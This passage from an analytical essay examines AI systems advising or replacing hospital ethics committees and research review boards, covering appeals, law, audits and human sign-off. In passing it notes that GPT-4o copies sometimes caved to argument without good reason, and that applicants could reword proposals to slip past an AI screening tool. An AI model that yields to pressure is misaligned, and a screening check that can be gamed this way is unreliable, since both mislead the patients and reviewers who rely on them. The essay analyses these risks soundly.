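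She could also ask a court for more time, but the judge may grant it only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital. The judge does not consider whether the committee was right. Pope reported before the 2023 amendment that nobody could challenge the committee's decision in court, and the amendment did not add a way to do so. *Tex. Health and Safety Code Section 166.045*, as reproduced by Public.Law, gives doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure immunity from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. Texas now gives families much of the hearing that Wolf wanted, but no appeal on the merits.

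### Research boards in the United States and the UK

The federal HHS rule requires an IRB that turns down a study to give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, in person or in writing. The rule does not specify what the board must do with the response, and institutions handle it differently. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, a different committee hears the appeal. UAMS's *Considering Appeals from PIs* (principal investigators) advises that committee's members to consider whether the researcher has supplied information that the first board lacked. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research* (2020), the appeal goes to the IRB, and if the refusal stands, it is final.

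Mid Michigan College's *IRB Appeals* provides for a second review by at least three people acceptable to both the researcher and the board, but the board makes the final decision. Middle Tennessee State University's *Appealing IRB Decision* treats the board's actions as final and not open to appeal, though researchers can take a grievance to the chair. Formal appeals may be fairly new. *Recent lawsuit suggests IRBs need a formal appeals process* reports that when two staff members at Virginia Commonwealth University designed an appeals process around 2010, they could not find another institution that had one.

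The federal rule gives a right of reply only to researchers, and only when a board refuses a study. Participants have no equivalent right to make a board reconsider an approval, and they may never learn that anything was in doubt. The rule also now requires most studies involving several US institutions to rely on a single board. That avoids the 43 separate reviews that Green and colleagues went through, but it leaves no second board to catch the first one's mistakes.

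In the UK, the Health Research Authority's operating procedures for NHS research ethics committees allow a researcher who receives an unfavourable opinion to submit a revised application or appeal. On appeal, a different committee reviews the unchanged application, whereas the US rule does not guarantee new reviewers.

New reviewers may also disagree with the first committee for no good reason. Of the fifteen English committees that Trace and Kolstoe compared, six rejected the same trial. If the second committee decided independently of the first and had the same 40 per cent chance of rejecting such a study, an appeal would give the researcher a 60 per cent chance of approval, even if the study was bad.

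### How many mistakes an appeal corrects

Suppose a first panel gets 20 per cent of yes-or-no cases wrong. Someone appeals every wrong verdict, and a second panel errs at the same rate, independently of the first. It corrects four-fifths of the mistakes, which leaves 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent of all cases, wrongly decided. If the hospital instead uses a model with the same error rate for both the first decision and the appeal, and the model gives the same answers each time, the figure stays at 20 per cent.

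This sum assumes that nobody appeals a right verdict. In practice people appeal because they lost, and a second panel that errs in a fifth of cases will overturn a fifth of the right verdicts that reach it. If both panels err at rate *e*, and people appeal a share *w* of the wrong verdicts and a share *r* of the right ones, the share of cases that end up wrong is

$$e - e(1-e)(w-r)$$

| Verdicts appealed | Wrong at the end, independent panel | Wrong at the end, same model repeating itself |
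|---|---|---|
| All the wrong ones, none of the right ones | 4% | 20% |
| Half the wrong ones, a tenth of the right ones | 13.6% | 20% |
| All of them | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the second panel replaces the first, so its mistakes do too, and nothing improves. An appeal system reduces mistakes only to the extent that people appeal wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Giving people good reasons for the verdict and access to the records helps, because someone who can see why she lost can better judge whether the verdict was wrong. Requiring the second panel to find a definite error before it overturns a verdict would also protect right verdicts, though some wrong ones would stand.

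The result in the first row also depends on the two panels judging independently. If the second panel adopts the first panel's verdict in half the appeals and judges independently in the rest, 12 per cent of cases stay wrong instead of 4. Panels that read the same misleading case description could do worse.

### Running the same model again

Running the same model again is not an appeal, because nobody reconsiders anything. The model usually returns the same verdict on the same file, as the small variation between runs in the kidney studies suggests, and any change is due to chance. If each run had a 5 per cent chance of reversing the verdict, a daughter who ran the system twenty times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting the answer she wanted at least once, without having given anyone a reason to change the verdict.

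She could add her objection to the file, which would give the model something new to respond to. But if the verdict changed, the hospital could not easily tell whether the model had changed it because of her argument or had simply given in, as copies of GPT-4o sometimes did in the debates that Hao and colleagues studied.

A committee that reconsiders its own verdict has some of the same limitations, since its members have the same blind spots as before and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. But they can ask the daughter what she thinks they missed, send someone to check the drug chart, and let a member who had doubts the first time reopen the argument.

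### Who could review a machine's verdict

If a family objects that the file was wrong, the hospital can correct it, for instance by adding the sedation, and run the same model again. This takes minutes, so the family shouldn't have to wait for a hearing. But the daughter would first have to see the case description, and correcting the file won't help her if she accepts the facts and disputes the weight the system gave to her father's faith.

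Appealing to a different model would help if it made different mistakes. Suppose two models each err in 20 of 100 cases, and 12 of those errors are the same. An appeal from one to the other then leaves at least 12 cases wrong. The high agreement between models in the studies by Mitsuyama and Soffer makes some shared errors likely, but does not show how many there are. A second model may be more useful for flagging cases than for deciding them, with people reviewing any case where the two verdicts differ. Agreement between the two models would be weak evidence that the first verdict was right.

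Only a human panel could give the daughter the hearing Wolf describes. Its members could question the physician, visit the patient and decide that the hospital's policy was wrong. To check the machine independently, they would have to decide before reading its verdict. Pope's objection also applies, because a panel of hospital employees would be judging a product their employer had chosen.

A hospital that replaced its committee with software would soon have trouble staffing an appeal panel, because nobody there would be getting practice at ethics consultation. A small hospital could avoid this by sharing a panel with others, much as Pope proposes. Whoever hears the appeal, the hospital must continue treatment in the meantime, because nobody can reverse a withdrawal after the patient has died. Texas requires the same during the committee's review.

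### Changing a position

An appeal corrects one verdict, but committees sometimes conclude that they have been deciding a whole class of cases wrongly. When that happens, a clinical committee can rewrite the hospital policy it drafted, or decide the next case differently and explain why. Wolf wants committees to evaluate themselves periodically, mainly by asking patients who have been through the process. Under the federal rule, research boards must re-examine many of the riskier studies at least once a year, so a board that has changed its view of a risk can apply the new view to research already under way.

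Changes in the law can also make old verdicts unsafe to copy. Since the 2023 amendment, a Texas committee that reviews a refusal to treat may not make "any judgment on the patient's quality of life", or consider a disability the patient had before admission unless it is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate. A committee that used to weigh these factors could stop at its next meeting. But the factors affected which patients' treatment it had agreed to end, so a model trained on its earlier verdicts would still have learned from them, even if the phrase "quality of life" appeared nowhere in the files.

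New verdicts would slowly displace old ones in the training data. If a committee with a steady caseload changes its position after ten years, new verdicts will take another ten to make up half of the data. Staff could add the new rule to a document store like the one in the Chat-IRB plan, but the software might retrieve abandoned precedents along with it. The plan's warnings about departures from earlier decisions would catch careless inconsistency, but they would also discourage members from deliberately changing position.

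Developers can delete outdated verdicts, label them by date or give recent ones more weight. But someone first has to decide that the old verdicts were wrong, and they cannot learn this from the training data alone. Wolf quotes an instruction attributed to Hippocrates that physicians should go about their work "concealing most things from the patient". A model trained on the decisions of doctors who followed that advice would score well for concealing things. The people who changed medical opinion included patients and lawyers whose views were not in the doctors' files. If a hospital disbanded its committee and retrained the system on its own output, the old position could persist indefinitely.

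### Legal rights to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, though it was not written with ethics committees in mind. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

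Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Stopping a ventilator certainly has a significant effect, but it is less clear that the decision is based "solely" on automated processing when a physician makes it after receiving an AI system's advice. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, an AI system's ethics advice might count if a hospital's doctors nearly always followed it.

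If Article 22 did apply, it might prohibit the system's use rather than help anyone appeal. Decisions covered by the article may rely on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and an unconscious man cannot consent himself. The article's rights also belong to him, as the person whose data the system processes. His daughter would have to exercise them for him while he was alive, because the GDPR does not cover the data of the dead.

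Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, as long as they based it on the system's output. It covers only systems in certain high-risk categories listed in an annex, which include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not ethics advice.

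The annex includes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, or that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. According to the Act's preamble, dispute resolution counts if its outcome has legal effects for the parties. A European committee with the powers of a Texas one might meet that description, but a committee that only advises probably would not. Even if Article 86 applied, the hospital would only have to explain the decision to the daughter, not reconsider it.

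## Accountability structures built for the AI system itself

A hospital that wants to use an imitation system cannot rely on existing law or the committee members who trained the system to provide accountability for its verdicts. The hospital has to build its own checks, and more powerful systems need more of them. A program that flags a missing consent form needs far fewer checks than one that could stop a ventilator.

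| | Checking documents | Advising a committee | Advising clinicians with no committee present | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The committee's office | A vote of the committee | The hospital's governing board | Legislation or regulation |
| Test before use | Files with planted faults | New cases, with a second committee as the baseline | The same, plus cases with facts missing | The same, run by outsiders |
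| Published standards | What the tool checks | Test results and known weaknesses | Those, and the cases it may handle | Those, and anonymised verdicts with reasons |
| Records | The file and the faults found | The advice and any departure from it | The case description, the advice and what the clinician did | Everything needed to run the case again |
| Audit | Occasional sample | Yearly sample | Every case, within days | Large random sample, by outsiders |
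| Human review | Staff also read the file | Members judge first, then read the advice | An ethicist on call | Appeal to people before anything irreversible happens |
| Power to suspend | The office | The chair | The ethicist or the hospital | A regulator |

None of the proposals described below covers all four uses, so the table extends them in places. The more power a system has, the more independent its testers should be. An office can test its own form-checker, but a system that can approve a study needs testers who neither sell it nor save money by using it.

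### Checking documents

Several review offices already offer AI tools to applicants. Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* describes software that comments on a draft application's clarity, its inconsistencies and whether the study might be exempt, before the usual official review. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers prompts for checking their documents against the board's own manual. A UC Tech (2025) conference page mentions a similar project at the University of California, San Francisco. Univo IRB (2025), a commercial board, uses AI in its administrative work and advertises "unparalleled speed and quality", which is a marketing claim rather than a test result.

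*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype for social scientists. Grohmann heads the research ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a publicly funded research institution in Vienna. Austrian law requires ethics review for biomedical research but not for social science, so many social scientists have no committee, even though journals and funders increasingly ask for proof of review. EthicAlly helps them find problems in a study before they submit it, but does not advise or replace committees.

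A researcher enters the research field, the country and the proposal on a web page. The software adds a long set of instructions and sends everything to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4, which returns a report within about a minute. The report checks the proposal against principles that every study must meet, such as informed consent, and others that apply only to some studies, such as care for people who have suffered trauma. It also gives a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggests changes. Claude wrote the first version of the instructions because Grohmann suspected that the model could best identify what information it needed.

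Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 fictional proposals written by ChatGPT, each around an ethical problem Grohmann had chosen. In one, an orthopaedic consultant plans to interview patients on his own ward and promises that refusing will not affect their care. EthicAlly flagged that patients who depend on him for treatment cannot refuse freely. It found the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals, including some written to obscure it. This result is encouraging, but Grohmann both set the problems and judged the answers, and had not yet compared the tool with human reviewers. The score also counts only missed problems, so a tool that raised every possible objection would have done just as well.

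Tools like this could make a committee's work harder as well as easier. Grohmann quotes the philosopher Philip Nickel's warning that applicants might use them to avoid wording that triggers a flag. A researcher could keep rewriting a proposal until the tool stopped flagging it, without changing the study. A committee that then checked the proposal with the same model would probably find nothing, so it should use a different model or have someone read the proposal without AI help.

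Even reading a document correctly can be difficult for a model. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* describes a system that reads consent forms to find out how researchers may reuse a trial's data. Its average accuracy was between 79.6 and 81.6 per cent, depending on the length of the passages it received. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could accurately and consistently extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese documents before building a tool to support ethical evaluation.

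Software that sorts studies needs stricter checks than software that proofreads them, because a sorting mistake could keep a risky study from reaching the board. Around 2024, the review office at the University of Texas at Arlington planned a trial in which AI would predict whether a study was exempt or needed expedited or full review. Appalachian State's tool also assesses whether a study is exempt, but it shows its assessment to the applicant, and the office still has to decide.

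### Advising a committee

Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, interviewed Joel Seah, one of the researchers behind Chat-IRB. Seah said IRBs were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, and no existing guidance specifically addressed such use. He expected commercial boards to adopt it first because they can build such systems quickly. An accreditation body for review programmes had already held a webinar on the subject.

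Nickel thinks committees should help develop these tools now, because otherwise they will adopt whatever is available. In his view, software could highlight the relevant parts of a protocol and suggest precedents, which would ease the members' workload and improve their reviews. A committee that takes part early can insist, for example, that the tool show members the passages on risk without offering a verdict. But members who helped build a tool may be reluctant to find fault with it, so someone else should audit it.

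Regulators have so far said more about researchers' use of AI than about committees' use of it. In the UK, the Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees research ethics committees in the health service. Its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) promises clearer expectations for researchers who use AI to write protocols or participant information, and training for committee members who review studies of AI. It does not cover members' own use of AI in reviewing. An HRA blog post acknowledges that the HRA needs to consider how it might use AI in its reviews. The HRA could easily make rules about this, since its *UK REC Policy document* (2026) explains that the law already requires it to publish requirements for committees and monitor compliance.

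In *Generative AI in animals in science*, Robinson (2026), chair of the UK committee that advises ministers on animal research, lists ways review bodies might use AI, from screening applications and taking minutes to making a first analysis of whether a study's benefits justify its harms. The committee endorses none of them and asks the government for clear guidance. It worries about confidentiality and public trust. It also worries about fabricated references, because a single false reference could have disastrous consequences if it helped to justify a licence. Robinson cites a ranking in which the most reliable models made things up in one response in 200 and the least reliable in almost a third. These general figures don't show how often a model would invent something in an ethics review.

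UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, is stricter with the people who assess grant applications. *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets assessors polish the language of their reviews with AI, but bars them from entering any part of an application into the software or asking it to summarise or evaluate one. A research ethics committee that adopted the same rule could not use Chat-IRB at all. The rule is partly meant to protect confidentiality, so running the model on the committee's own servers would answer some of the objection.

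US federal bodies have had less capacity to write guidance. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* reports that the health department dissolved its advisory committee on human research protections in 2025 and that the Office for Human Research Protections lost staff, including its director. Former committee members make up much of a successor body, but its first project is about how institutions oversee studies outside the federal rules, not AI. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include material for boards on using AI responsibly in their own offices.

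Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) summarises a journal article that calls for guidelines on using AI to prepare and review applications, with people making the final decisions. Two of its authors work for Advarra, which runs commercial review boards and would have to follow any such guidelines. In Kusterbeck's article, the bioethicist Brian Earp, who worked on Chat-IRB, asks for openness about how a tool works, continuing checks on its performance and protection of confidential protocols. He also wants institutions to adapt the tools to local circumstances.

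Earp's conditions would be enough for a tool that finds precedents. If the tool also recommends a verdict, the board should record the recommendation in its minutes. Otherwise, a researcher whose study the board refuses could not tell whether the objection came from the members or from the software.

### Advising clinicians with no committee present

A doctor who asks an AI system for ethics advice at night may be the only person who reads the answer. If she forgot to mention that the patient was sedated, no committee member will notice the omission. Before using such a system, the hospital should therefore test whether it asks for important facts missing from a case description. A system that recommends withdrawing a ventilator without asking about sedation should fail, even if its recommendation would be right for the facts it received.

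The hospital could also limit the system to recommending reversible steps. If it wrongly recommends ventilation until morning, the patient gets some hours of unwanted treatment, whereas if it wrongly recommends stopping, he dies. The limit can also cause harm, because treatment can be painful and a patient may clearly have refused it. For those cases, the hospital needs an ethicist the doctor can call at night.

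Hospitals have fewer proposals to borrow, because most of the guidance and pilots concern research. EthicAlly declines to advise even on clinical research, mainly because Grohmann was concerned about the legal consequences of doing so without the proper qualifications. Klugman would let doctors consult such tools only where hospital policy allows it. That policy could require the doctor to put the case description and the system's advice in the patient's chart, where the family could ask to see them. Most ethics services handle so few cases that an ethicist could review every one the next morning.

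### Deciding

Grohmann knew of no proposal to automate ethics review completely and expected any attempt to face formidable legal, political and cultural barriers. The plan for Chat-IRB, by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, leaves final decisions to people. But Seah, who discussed the plan in a later interview, considers it technically feasible to program a system that analyses a study and justifies approving or refusing it, with little or no meaningful human participation.

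Mohammad Hosseini, first author of the article that Advarra describes, objects that such "value-laden decisions can't be delegated to algorithms". This correctly describes US law on research boards, since only a member can approve a study under expedited review. But legislators could change that rule, so the objection needs a further argument if it is also about what they could do. They would have good reasons not to change it, because it is difficult to detect the system's mistakes and to hold anyone responsible for them.

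If legislators allowed an AI system to approve studies, they could start with a narrow class of low-risk studies and leave refusals to people, as expedited review does. An outside body would have to test the system, and a regulator would need the power to suspend it, much as US agencies can suspend a board's use of expedited review. But a regulator will hesitate to suspend a system that handles 2,000 studies a year if nobody else can review them. An institution that lets a system decide therefore has to keep enough trained people to take over.

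### What an audit can establish

Suppose auditors draw 100 of a system's verdicts at random and find no serious errors. The system may still make some. If it errs at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen verdicts contain no error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the error rate *p* is about 3 per cent, an audit of 100 verdicts has a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors. A clean audit of that size therefore lets the auditors say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. For a system that gives 2,000 verdicts a year, that could mean up to about 60 serious errors a year. If the auditors found one error, the upper limit would rise to about 4.7 per cent, or 93 verdicts a year.

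Bringing the limit down to 0.5 per cent, or ten verdicts a year, would require about 600 audited verdicts without a serious error. The HRA reports that 3,990 studies received a final opinion from a UK research ethics committee in 2025. If one system had given all those opinions, a clean audit of 100 verdicts would have been compatible with nearly 120 serious errors, and a clean audit of 600 with about 20.

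A single hospital could not collect enough cases. The national survey by Fox and colleagues found that US ethics services handled a median of three consultations a year. At that rate, a hospital would need 33 years to reach 100 cases and 200 years to reach 600. Hospitals that use the same system would have to pool their cases and agree on what to count. They would also have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model substantially, because the old results might not hold for the new version.

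These figures also assume that the sample resembles the cases people worry about. If only ten of the 100 verdicts concern high-risk studies, and all ten are sound, the error rate for such studies could be as high as 26 per cent. Auditors should therefore sample high-risk studies separately and more heavily. They also need to recognise errors. If they notice only half of the serious errors, the upper limit after a clean audit of 100 verdicts is about 6 per cent instead of 3.

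EthicAlly's score depends on who decides what counts as an error. The one problem it missed was in a proposal to offer homeless people incentives to take up work. Grohmann regarded the proposal as an attempt to make people conform to social norms, while EthicAlly assessed it as harmless. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have agreed with EthicAlly, so a different judge might have given it 25 out of 25.

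Anyone can check whether a system invented a reference, ignored a fact in the file or approved a study without the consent that the law requires. Other errors are harder to establish, so auditors could count a verdict as a serious error only if reviewers from several committees, working separately, all consider it indefensible. Some of the reviewers should come from outside medicine, and none should work for the supplier or for the hospital that uses the system. This standard would leave many disputed verdicts out of the count, but the auditors could publish those separately. Using the original committee's verdicts as the standard would be simpler, but it would count the committee's mistakes as correct.

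In the interview on Chat-IRB, Seah suggests a national database of anonymised decision summaries from many boards, which could help them agree on a reasonable standard of protection for each type of study. He also wants boards to audit their stored decisions for bias and label any biased ones they keep. He thinks AI has an advantage because people may be unable to correct a bias even after learning of it, whereas developers can monitor a model's output and retrain it. But a database of past decisions will not help with a bias that most boards share.

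### Human sign-off

Nearly all these proposals end with a person signing off on the software's verdict. The signature identifies someone who must answer for the verdict, but it catches mistakes only if the signer is able and willing to reject a bad verdict.

In a small randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with a language model's advice available. All of them had taken a course on using AI that covered how to assess its output critically. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors made less accurate diagnoses than those whose advice was sound. This suggests that training and the freedom to ignore the software are not enough to prevent its mistakes from affecting diagnoses. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better with no advice.

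Members of an ethics committee might do worse than those physicians. Kusterbeck reports Seah's point that doctors generally have the medical knowledge to judge an AI tool's recommendation, while many IRBs have no ethicist who could judge its ethical arguments. There is little direct evidence, and Grohmann found hardly any empirical research testing the concerns raised about AI in ethics review.

A reliable system makes it harder for its human reviewer to stay attentive. Suppose the system makes ten serious errors in 2,000 verdicts a year, and one person signs about 40 verdicts a week. She will come across an error about once every five weeks, or once in 200 verdicts. Few people would read the 200th verdict as carefully as the first. Nobody can tell from her override rate whether she is still paying attention, because a low rate could mean that the system is good or that she is careless.

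The hospital could find out by occasionally giving her a verdict it knows to be wrong, then step in before anyone acts on it. If she rejects 40 out of 50 such verdicts, she probably catches about 80 per cent of errors of that kind, and about two of the ten real errors would get past her. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so she could miss more than two. She would catch more if she recorded her own judgement before reading the system's, but that would take up much of the time the system saves.

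Seah asks whether a board without much expertise in ethics should defer, to some degree, to a system that has proved accurate and reliable. This is reasonable when the system only advises, provided that someone has established its reliability. But if the members defer nearly every time, the system is in effect making the decisions, and their signatures add little protection. It should then have to meet the standards for a system that makes decisions.

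Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

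These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices. Because the annex does not list ethics advice, many imitation systems may fall outside Article 14, although software that advises on a patient's treatment might count as a medical device. A hospital could adopt the same requirements voluntarily, but it would still have to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes, because making people aware of over-reliance does not stop it.

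### Letting the public write the principles

Audits and signatures control a system after someone has chosen its values. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) is about who chooses them. Abiri starts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training its models. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and the training rewards answers that fit them. Anyone can read and criticise the principles, but a private company wrote them, and Abiri thinks a company cannot legitimately make such political choices on everyone's behalf.

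He proposes that the public help write a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require developers to use it in training all the most advanced models in the jurisdiction. He calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will transform power relationships and that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim.

EthicAlly illustrates this problem. Grohmann chose Claude partly because of its constitution, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but also on commercial sources such as Apple's terms of service. When he submitted a fictional study of undocumented migrants, EthicAlly's report described EU border policies as "rooted in histories of colonial control and racialized exclusion". Some committees would agree with that description, while others would object strongly. The wording probably reflects Grohmann's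 instructions to consider the political context as well as Claude's constitution, but Austrian researchers and the people they study had no say in the constitution.

A public constitution would help less with verdicts in particular cases. Abiri himself writes that Constitutional AI does little to explain individual decisions, because the reasoning behind them may remain hidden even when the principles are public. The principles are also too general to settle a hard case. In the ventilator case, a citizens' assembly might agree that doctors should respect a patient's beliefs and should not prolong dying pointlessly. The daughter and the clinicians could both accept those principles and still disagree about her father's care.

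Public drafting would be more useful for rules that limit a system. An assembly could decide whether a system may ever recommend ending treatment, whether it may consider a patient's likely quality of life, and how much risk a study can carry before people must review it. Legislators already make some of these choices for human committees, as Texas did when it barred them from judging quality of life. Otherwise, an engineer would set many of these limits without consulting anyone outside the company.

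A single constitution for a whole country could still override minorities. If most citizens thought that ventilation without hope of recovery was pointless, every hospital's system might learn to give little weight to a faith like the father's. The assembly could write in protection for such beliefs, but it might not think to do so if none of its members shared them. Someone would also have to judge whether a particular verdict complied with the constitution, and for the daughter, that judgment would have to come before the ventilator was switched off.
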